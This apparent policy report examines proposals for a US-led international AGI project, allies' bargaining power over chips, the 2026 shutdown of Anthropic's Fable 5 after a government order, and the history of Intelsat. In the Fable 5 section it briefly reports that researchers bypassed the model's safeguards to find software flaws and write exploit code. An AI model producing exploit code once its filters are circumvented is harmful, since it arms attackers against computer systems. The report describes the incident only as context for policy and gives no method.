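The threat would be hard to carry out, though. Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to stop ASML from supplying or servicing TSMC as well as customers in the United States. ASML would then lose its most important customers. Machines already in TSMC's factories would keep working for a while, which would give Washington time to retaliate, and ASML would be vulnerable because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

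Taiwan is in an even weaker position. TSMC is nearly as hard to replace as ASML, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, as Belfield says East Asian allies generally do. American subsidies have encouraged TSMC to build factories in the United States. In 2024 Belfield was unsure how much this would achieve, because the company planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Taiwan would also not get the special rights that Forethought's plan gives to founders.

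The United States and the Netherlands already have a smaller dispute of this kind. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Dutch foreign ministry objects to the United States making rules for Dutch exports.

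The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." But Bakolia reports that if the bill passes, he plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it. In his reported remarks he did not threaten to withhold EUV machines. ASML expects only about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, and the Dutch might take greater risks if they thought they were about to lose all influence over AGI. Still, the dispute suggests that in ordinary times Washington is more willing to pressure its suppliers than to share power with them.

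The United States can also secure supplies by cooperating with other countries. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chips, minerals and energy. The first members' signatures were non-binding (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*). The Netherlands joined in June 2026, hoping to strengthen its economic security and trading position (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The EU signed the same month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan has guest status (Elcano Royal Institute, *Pax Silica*).

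On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a further declaration on protecting technology and infrastructure. The Netherlands did not sign. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration and lists five working groups proposed to carry it out. The groups would cover areas such as supply chains, security and AI adoption, but none would build models jointly. These countries are helping Washington protect its supply chain without getting a vote on how American companies develop AI. Non-binding declarations are weaker than the guaranteed deliveries Forethought has in mind, but they require the United States to give up much less.

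### Would talent, legitimacy or reassurance justify sharing?

Belfield expects the United Kingdom and Canada to contribute AI researchers. Forethought adds that foreign researchers may hesitate to help the United States dominate the world, and that the best American researchers may be reluctant to work for their government. Both groups might be more willing to join an international project and accept its strict security. This is plausible, but neither source estimates how many people would refuse to work for the United States alone. Companies already recruit worldwide, and Google DeepMind is based in London, so the argument works better against a national government project. Belfield notes that many secure government facilities employ only citizens.

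Legitimacy has practical value if other countries can get AI from another supplier. Forethought thinks allies could threaten to close their markets to American AI. China is also offering an alternative. Xi Jinping has said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and has proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the positions of other leaders, including Xi.

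A joint project would address some of this criticism. But the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal don't include India or any country from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The project would probably gain more legitimacy among America's allies than in the countries China is courting.

Reassurance matters most if China expects to lose the race. Belfield thinks a rival in that position could accept American dominance, negotiate, or turn to coercion, from sanctions and espionage to blockades and military strikes. A joint project might make negotiation easier because the United States could not easily hide a training run from its partners. The partners would need to know when the run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. The project could share some of this information with China.

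However, Belfield's plan gives allies only a right to be consulted, so for it to reassure China, China would have to believe that consultation could restrain a president who wanted to use AGI as a weapon. To offer more reassurance, the United States would have to give its allies the power to block such use, which is the part of sharing control it would find hardest to accept.

The day after Pax Silica was signed in November, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman said that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" around AI, according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). Her response is only weak evidence of how China would react to a project in which allies could block American decisions, because a pact to protect supply chains is very different. The United States can also offer China some reassurance on its own. In September the two governments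 agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

Forethought also argues that the United States itself would benefit from having its partners check American power. But a president would have to negotiate the agreement, and those checks would limit what that president could do.

### What would sharing cost the United States?

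Joint decisions take longer. Belfield considers requiring consensus, giving each country one vote, and linking votes to contributions. He concludes that all three could lead to deadlock or to other countries outvoting the United States, so he would leave the final decisions to Washington. Delays are likely even then, since the F-35 programme, his main model, is notorious for running late and over budget.

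Forethought's plan could cause longer delays, because the United States would need its partners' agreement to deploy a model. Spreading data centres across the founding countries may also slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Frontier models are far larger, so the delay for them could be quite different.

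Belfield would limit leaks by keeping the computing clusters in the United States, protected by American security agencies. He points out that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). But the four founding countries that Forethought chose for their chip industries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are outside that group. The project would therefore need new security arrangements with the countries whose hardware it needs most.

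The United States would also have to share the benefits. Its 52 percent stake would leave 48 percent of the project's profits to others, whereas under private development most of the leading companies are American. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so the whole stock market could suffer if a joint project kept them from profiting from frontier AI. He would therefore let companies profit. He also expects the United States to get the first and greatest access to the project's AI, as it does with the F-35.

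### What if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion?

Forethought describes two scenarios. In one, American leaders think AI will be about as important as electricity, flight or the internet. In the other, they take an intelligence explosion seriously. They think AI research could become 100,000 times more efficient in its use of computing power within a year, or that the economy could start doubling every year.

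Cost-sharing matters more in the first scenario, where leaders see AI as an ordinary, if very large, industry. Those leaders have little reason to pay for a government project at all, and threats by allies to use force over it would not be believable. At $1 trillion, the financial case is weak, so Washington would probably leave AI to companies and buy the chips it needs.

If US leaders expect an intelligence explosion, they should be willing to spend almost any amount, so cost-sharing matters less. US allies may also fear losing all power and be willing to do more to prevent it. Forethought mentions threats of cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war, and argues that these might not need to be very credible because its plan asks so little of the United States.

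That argument is incomplete, because an intelligence explosion would also make sole control more valuable. If the project's profits doubled every year, a 52 percent share would be worth as much as the whole project was worth about 11 months earlier. Sharing would therefore cost little financially if it prevented a war or a long delay. But leaders who care mainly about having more power than other countries would still see 48 percent of the gains going elsewhere.

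Timing also matters for the supplier countries, which would have to bargain before the intelligence explosion began. If algorithms became 100,000 times more efficient, a system that once cost $1 trillion to train could cost $10 million. The United States could then do far more with the chips it already had, so a threat to withhold new ones would be much weaker. But before the explosion, American leaders might not yet believe it was coming. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if they do believe it, but that they probably won't.

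### What is the administration's position?

As of late 2026, the Trump administration wants partners for its supply chain but opposes international control of AI. The State Department said in November that "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" (SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI). In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global governance framework and advised countries against trying to build every layer of the technology themselves, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

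After meeting Xi in September, Trump said he would rather not combine American and Chinese AI efforts: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

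Neither remark explicitly rules out an American-led project with allies. But under Forethought's treaty, even American companies would need the project's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and this administration seems unlikely to agree to that. Belfield's partnership would be easier to accept because Washington would stay in charge and companies would keep earning money. It would still need large amounts of public money for work that companies are already doing.

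Forethought wrote its plan partly in case some event suddenly changed political opinion. The break-in at Hugging Face has not had that effect. The administration's accord with six developers, signed two months after the break-in became public, creates no enforceable federal requirements.

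## Why would other governments join, or build their own?

Other governments would join a US-led AGI project, or build their own, mainly because they fear exclusion. A country without a frontier model depends on the companies that own one and the government that can give them orders. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and its allies lost access the same evening. Allies could join a US-led project as junior members, but so far no one is offering that. They could negotiate more reliable access, but the US government could later withdraw it. They could also build a frontier model without the United States, but that would cost far more than any group of allies has committed.

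Forethought expects other countries to have little control over AGI and get little of the benefit if the United States builds it alone, whether through a government project, a company or a partnership of the two. At worst, they could lose all power. Leicht similarly argues that if frontier systems become strong enough to threaten a state's monopoly on violence, a country must either own one or be at the mercy of those who do.

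Both arguments assume that the best models stay well ahead of the rest. If a model a year behind the frontier could do nearly the same work, a country could make do with it, and losing access to the best models would be inconvenient but wouldn't threaten its independence. Leicht used to give this possibility more weight, but he thinks the evidence is increasingly against it.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

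On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national and threatening civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone.

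Lutnick did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the administration gave no public reasons at the time to compare with Anthropic's account.

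On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. None of the reported conditions gave foreign customers any assurance. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request,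 so Washington could restrict access without issuing an order.

### Could Washington do it again?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also permit a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. But Lutnick applied the requirement to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

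It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export. A user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

The government could reply that access leaks the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

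Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before Lutnick lifted it. The legal doubts should give allies little reassurance, though, because Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objects to how the government used its power and asks for a transparent process set out in law.

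A second shutdown might also be easier for the US government to sustain. In June, American users lost the models too, which presumably gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If companies learn to verify nationality, or limit access to approved partners as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, a future order could cut off only foreign users.

### How did allies react?

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Anthropic shutdown another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty and said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Canada's leader said the shutdown showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies, Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports.

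After access to Anthropic was blocked, politicians with little else in common called for more technology to be developed in Europe. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* relays reactions that Euronews collected. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, wanted more investment in European technology. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted Fable 5 back and Dutch models developed faster. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, although it had been public for only three days.

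Leicht thinks the harm to allies was unintended. In his view, the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity, used the quickest tool available, and did not seriously consider the effect abroad. This is arguably worse for allies than deliberate pressure. They could answer pressure with concessions or threats, but neither helps much if the people making the decision are not thinking about allies.

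### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies, usually before release, under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it seemed to be losing this access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

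Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI had still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

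The administration then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

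Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests these models. Few other countries could expect to regain access through lobbying and a royal summit.

### Could allies negotiate secure access?

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France three days after the shutdown. Several delegations talked with Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water operators, had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their computer systems.

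President Macron of France argued that wider access was in America's interest too, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This is a good commercial argument, but it had limited force in June, when Washington was willing to shut off American customers as well.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models such as Fable 5 and should secure access to them through contracts, tied to investments in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Leicht also considers negotiated access the best option for now. He wants allies to become good at using AI and to make the American AI industry depend on them, so that cutting them off would hurt both sides.

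However, a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order. An access agreement would have to bind the US government, and Leicht doubts that anything reliably binds an administration that acts quickly and for domestic reasons while Congress is paralysed. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials who see the models that way will want to keep the power to withdraw access.

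An ally would be more secure if it held a copy of the weights in its own data centre, where no one in Washington could switch the model off. But handing over weights is much more clearly an export than answering prompts, so Washington would probably have to approve it. The ally would also have to protect the weights from spies.

Countries can already download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. These models are a useful fallback because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But they would become outdated if developers stopped publishing new ones, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to continue. He thinks Europe needs several AI providers of its own.

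### What would junior membership protect?

A treaty could give allies votes as well as access. Under Forethought's plan, major decisions would need the consent of two thirds of the nine founding members, so any four could block one. The United States could block one alone, since everyone else together would hold only 48 percent of the votes. Members would also have the right to buy the most advanced chips.

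This would have given allies only partial protection in a case like Fable 5. The draft treaty makes the timing of a model's deployment a major decision but has no rule about withdrawing a model, so the United States might be able to treat withdrawal as an ordinary decision and make it alone. An American contractor would also remain subject to American export law. Allies would need a further clause barring members from using domestic law to cut off one another's access.

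Most members have no frontier training runs to give up, so they would lose little at first from the ban on outside runs. But the ban would also stop them from starting their own runs if the project treated them badly. Belfield's plan has a different weakness because it gives allies only a right to be consulted, and Britain's experience in September suggests that consultation has little influence once the White House has decided.

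Forethought recommends that the other democracies form a coalition, then negotiate with the United States as a group. They could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke into a market American companies dominated. A credible plan for an independent project could therefore be useful even to governments that would rather join an American one.

### Building without the United States

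Some European researchers want an independent European project. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich has called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in large AI models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run its own capable models because someone could switch off the American ones at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons.

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* just after the Fable 5 shutdown to work out what such a project would take. He thinks willing governments plausibly have enough energy, talent and money, and perhaps even enough semiconductors, to reach the frontier, but only if they commit everything to it. No country could do this alone, and only a bloc could hope to withstand American pressure. Governments would have to provide most of the funding because capital markets outside the United States are too shallow.

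Leicht expects the first members to be the EU, Canada and Australia. The EU would bring its industry and tax base, Canada would bring its researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea could also contribute much, but he doubts they would reliably join, since they depend on American security guarantees. Without them, the coalition would have ASML's lithography machines but not South Korea's memory chips, and it would still need Taiwan's factories.

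Leicht expects the United States to use trade and military cooperation against the project, and to offer individual members better deals if they leave. For example, it might offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. A member that left would take its contribution with it and make the others doubt one another. Leicht suggests members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, which would be technically simple but politically hard.

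Leicht would prefer to keep allies closely tied to the American industry, but he thinks an independent project may become the only option if American policy keeps getting worse. He is sceptical of the idea but takes it seriously, and he says readers can treat his essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that it would never work. Even companies near the frontier are struggling. xAI, for example, now rents computing power to Anthropic.

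Europe would start well behind. Mistral, France's leading AI company, was reportedly raising money in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years. He adds that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that German power generation has dropped to its 1985 level.

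### What have governments committed?

In September 2026, Canada pledged 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany pledged 100 million euros to a model that LawZero is developing, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero is a Montreal organisation founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its "Scientist AI" is meant to stick to facts while remaining creative, to speed up research and to help people supervise AI agents.

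The two pledges total about 190 million euros. The table compares them with larger sums from earlier in this report, assuming a euro is worth $1.15.

| Project or spending | Amount | Multiple of the LawZero pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian and German pledges to LawZero | About €190 million | 1 |
| CFG's proposed CERN for AI, over three years | €30–35 billion | About 160–180 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion | Nearly 1,000 |
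| Largest training run by 2030, in Forethought's projection | $1 trillion | About 4,600 |

The four companies take a little over two hours to spend as much as Canada and Germany pledged. LawZero has a different aim, so it doesn't need to match them. A trustworthy model that could monitor other companies' agents would be valuable even if it was less capable than those agents. But it would not replace Fable 5 for a hospital or bank that had lost access.

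The European Commission has announced AI "gigafactories", large computing sites meant to give Europe its own computing power. It has also proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. These plans could provide some of the computing power a frontier developer would need, but Europe would still lack the developer. The Commission also isn't trying to do without American models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the G7 summit, less than a week after the shutdown, that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models available.

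### What would non-members get?

Most countries could neither build a frontier model nor afford much of a stake in someone else's. Forethought's draft treaty would offer them benefits if they remained "in good standing", which means that they had verifiably not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and had not attacked a member, for example through hacking. They would receive:

- cheap but restricted access to models that the project chose to make available
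- the right to trade in AI products
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty or persecute people on their soil
- a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable
- part of a 10 percent stake in the project

Half of that stake would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. Suppose that 150 countries with six billion people were in good standing, and that the project made an annual profit of $1 trillion. A country of 60 million people would receive $333 million from the equal half and $500 million from the population half, or about $14 per person. A country of 600,000 would get about $560 per person. For the larger country, the money would help but would not make up for much lost work if AGI displaced its exports.

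Countries that lost good standing would lose all of this and be shut out of AI-related trade. The project's voting members would decide by a two-thirds majority which countries were in good standing. The United States could not remove a country by itself, but it could keep a removed country out indefinitely if reinstatement also needed a two-thirds majority.

Non-members would have further reasons for distrust. They would have to give up frontier training at the start, but most of the benefits would come later. Only members could buy advanced chips, so a non-member would find it increasingly hard to start its own project if members broke their promises. Members could also amend the treaty without non-members' consent. The interim arrangements would end within five years of AGI, when non-members would have much less to bargain with than they do now.

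The Fable 5 shutdown makes the offer of model access look especially weak, since the project could withdraw access in an evening. A country might reasonably prefer money paid in advance or computing hardware on its own territory, because these are harder to take back. It might still accept the draft terms, because refusing would leave it with no access, no share of the profits and no promise about its sovereignty.

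### China's options

Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to include China, so it leaves China out of the founding group. If China stayed out altogether and kept training frontier models, members would cut it off from AI-related trade and try to stop chip suppliers from selling to it. China would then have more reason to race, steal the project's model weights or use force.

China could also join later if the founders agreed to admit it, but it would have to stop unapproved frontier training and accept outside checks. Even if it bought the whole 23 percent stake open to non-founders, it could not block a major decision alone, since that takes more than a third of the votes. Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept these terms if they believed they could reach AGI themselves, but they might if they expected to lose the race to AGI.

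A third possibility is to build institutions in which China has more influence. In July 2026, the month after the Fable 5 shutdown, China hosted the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi has also proposed a shared open-source community among the BRICS countries. A government that has just seen Washington switch off a model may value one it can download, even if it is less capable, but that government would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version. This kind of cooperation is also much more limited than a joint AGI project, in which members would pay for training runs and vote on how to use the results.

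The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. The dialogue and incident channel they set up in September could help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but they give neither side any control over what the other builds.

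## How did governments and companies build Intelsat?

The United States shared control of a new technology with its allies in 1964, when it joined with Canada, Japan, Australia and Western European governments to found Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The members owned the network together, an American company called COMSAT managed it, and manufacturers built the satellites under contract. Intelsat shows that governments can jointly own a system with both commercial and strategic value. It is weaker evidence that they could do the same with AGI, because the United States controlled the rockets, the armed forces could use separate satellites, and no company yet had a satellite business to lose.

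### Why not leave satellites to AT&T?

In 1960 AT&T ran most American telephone service and handled almost all international calls from the United States. That year it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, for permission to launch an experimental satellite. It hoped to follow this quickly with a commercial system. The request surprised the government, which had no policy on the subject, according to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history that NASA publishes.

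AT&T could probably have connected the United States and Europe sooner than anyone else, but American officials wanted a different kind of network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes their objections. AT&T was developing medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs dozens of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geosynchronous satellite orbits much higher and circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over one region and works with simpler stations. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries, because most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

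President Kennedy cared about those countries because he was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there. In his 1961 speech calling for a Moon landing, he also asked for $50 million to speed up worldwide satellite communications (Cochetti, 2024). The State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a political matter, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly.

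The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought legislation would take too long, while two other departments preferred public ownership. The administration settled on a private company with strong government influence. In *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, Slotten describes this as a break with the previous administration, which had treated satellites as an extension of ordinary telecommunications.

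### A private company with public duties

The US Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. COMSAT would be a company that earned profits for its shareholders, not a government agency.

Congress reserved half of COMSAT's shares for approved carriers, companies that transmit calls and messages for the public, and barred them from owning more than half. The carriers included AT&T, ITT and Western Union, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. No other shareholder could own more than 10 percent of the voting stock. To encourage wide ownership, the first shares could cost at most $100 each. COMSAT sold them in June 1964 and raised $200 million, but it could not meet demand.

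The company had 15 directors, all American citizens. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, the carriers elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not choose all the carriers' directors by itself. In 1969, *Public Law 91-3* made the carriers' number of seats depend on how much of the stock they owned. They would keep all six if they owned at least 45 percent of the shares, lose seats in steps below that, and have none if they owned less than 8 percent.

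AT&T thus had a stake in the new business without controlling it. But it also competed with that business, because it had undersea telephone cables. American officials pressed the company to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over new cables wherever both were practical.

Congress gave the government several ways to supervise COMSAT. The FCC had to approve the system's technical characteristics, ensure competitive bidding and fair access, and make sure savings reached telephone customers. COMSAT had to tell the State Department about its negotiations with foreign parties. If the company acted against the purposes of the law, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. COMSAT, the FCC and the president each had to report to Congress every year.

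On paper, these rules met all three tests of public accountability for Americans: regular disclosure, an independent regulator and a court that could intervene. They did not give the same protection to people in the countries about to become COMSAT's partners.

### The bargain of 1964

The United States had launched communications satellites, but European countries had not. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc instead. When COMSAT wanted to talk to countries separately, the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to letters in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

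That collection also contains the American position paper for the first meeting, in Rome in February 1964. It predicted that American bargaining power might peak in the system's early years. The Europeans knew the United States would dominate at first, so their main interest would be to prevent a permanent monopoly. They might require assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one.

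The United States could launch satellites alone, but it needed foreign consent to use them for international telephone calls, because each call required a ground station at the other end. In August 1964, only two years after Congress authorised COMSAT, the United States and its foreign partners signed interim agreements and promised to negotiate definitive ones later. The American negotiators had kept the group small, partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

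The governments signed one agreement. Each government could also sign a second, the Special Agreement, or choose a public or private body to sign it. Whoever signed the Special Agreement would invest in the system. Britain chose its Postmaster General, West Germany its post office and the United States COMSAT. Each investor paid a fixed percentage, called its quota, of an estimated $200 million in costs, and held the same percentage of the satellites and of the votes on the governing committee.

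The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. At talks in Geneva in June 1964, Soviet officials objected that this method gave the United States majority control and took little account of television. The Soviet Union never joined, and later proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in which each country would have one vote.

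### How the votes worked

The governing committee had to seek unanimous agreement. If it failed, it could settle ordinary questions by a simple majority of the votes cast, which the United States had on its own. But a meeting was valid only if other members with at least 8.5 percent of the votes also attended.

Fourteen kinds of major decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the charges for using the system. For some of these decisions, the extra 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Forethought describes this reduction, but the treaty limited it to the first two stages of the project, which were an experimental service in 1965 and basic global coverage. Decisions about later improvements always needed the full 12.5 percent.

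As new countries joined, everyone's share shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total. The United States began with 61.0 percent, according to the treaty reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), and the 19 listed quotas add up to exactly 100 with that figure. The American share could therefore never fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent. Forethought mistakenly gives the starting quota as 60.1 percent, which would have produced a minimum of 49.9 percent rather than the 50.5 percent it reports, but it is right that the United States could not lose its majority.

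The treaty's quotas also show who could block a decision:

| Percentage of votes | At the start | If newcomers took the full 17 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed for a major decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed after 60 days, where the lower threshold applied | 69.5 | 59.1 |

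At the start, the European founders could block any major decision by voting together, because the United States could get only 8.5 percent of the vote from non-European members. After 60 days, exactly 8.5 percent was enough, so Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply the additional votes the United States needed. Britain, with 8.4 percent, could not quite do so alone. The American negotiators had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to Europe.

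New members could weaken the Europeans further. If the newcomers all came from outside Europe and took their full 17 percent, the United States could get the 12.5 percent it needed without any European founder, even before the 60 days had passed. It would also keep its majority and its veto over major decisions.

In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they respected one another's interests, or because the smaller members saw little point in forcing votes they would lose. In its plan for AGI, Forethought borrows Intelsat's combination of an American majority and higher thresholds for major decisions.

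### Who built the satellites?

Intelsat bought its satellites from manufacturers. COMSAT normally had to invite bids and choose the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread the work among member countries, in rough proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. Contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval.

American companies were well ahead, so a rule that favoured the best bid also favoured them. COMSAT ordered its first satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes Aircraft before the treaty existed, and the treaty exempted earlier contracts from its bidding rules. Hughes also built the second series and TRW the third. Pelton (2025) recalls that Intelsat bought from Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace from the late 1960s to the 1980s.

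Under the treaty, Intelsat members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the rule did not cover rockets. A European manufacturer could therefore learn from the project but had no free licence to use what it learned in a competing network. These terms were narrower than Forethought suggests when it says that members got free access to all inventions and technical information.

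Early Bird went into orbit on 6 April 1965. According to Whalen, it had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at almost a tenth of the price. The third series of satellites completed global coverage in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched Apollo 11 land on the Moon. Global coverage came nearly two years after the treaty's target of late 1967, but within five years of signing. More than 60 countries had joined by the end of the decade, according to the University of Otago.

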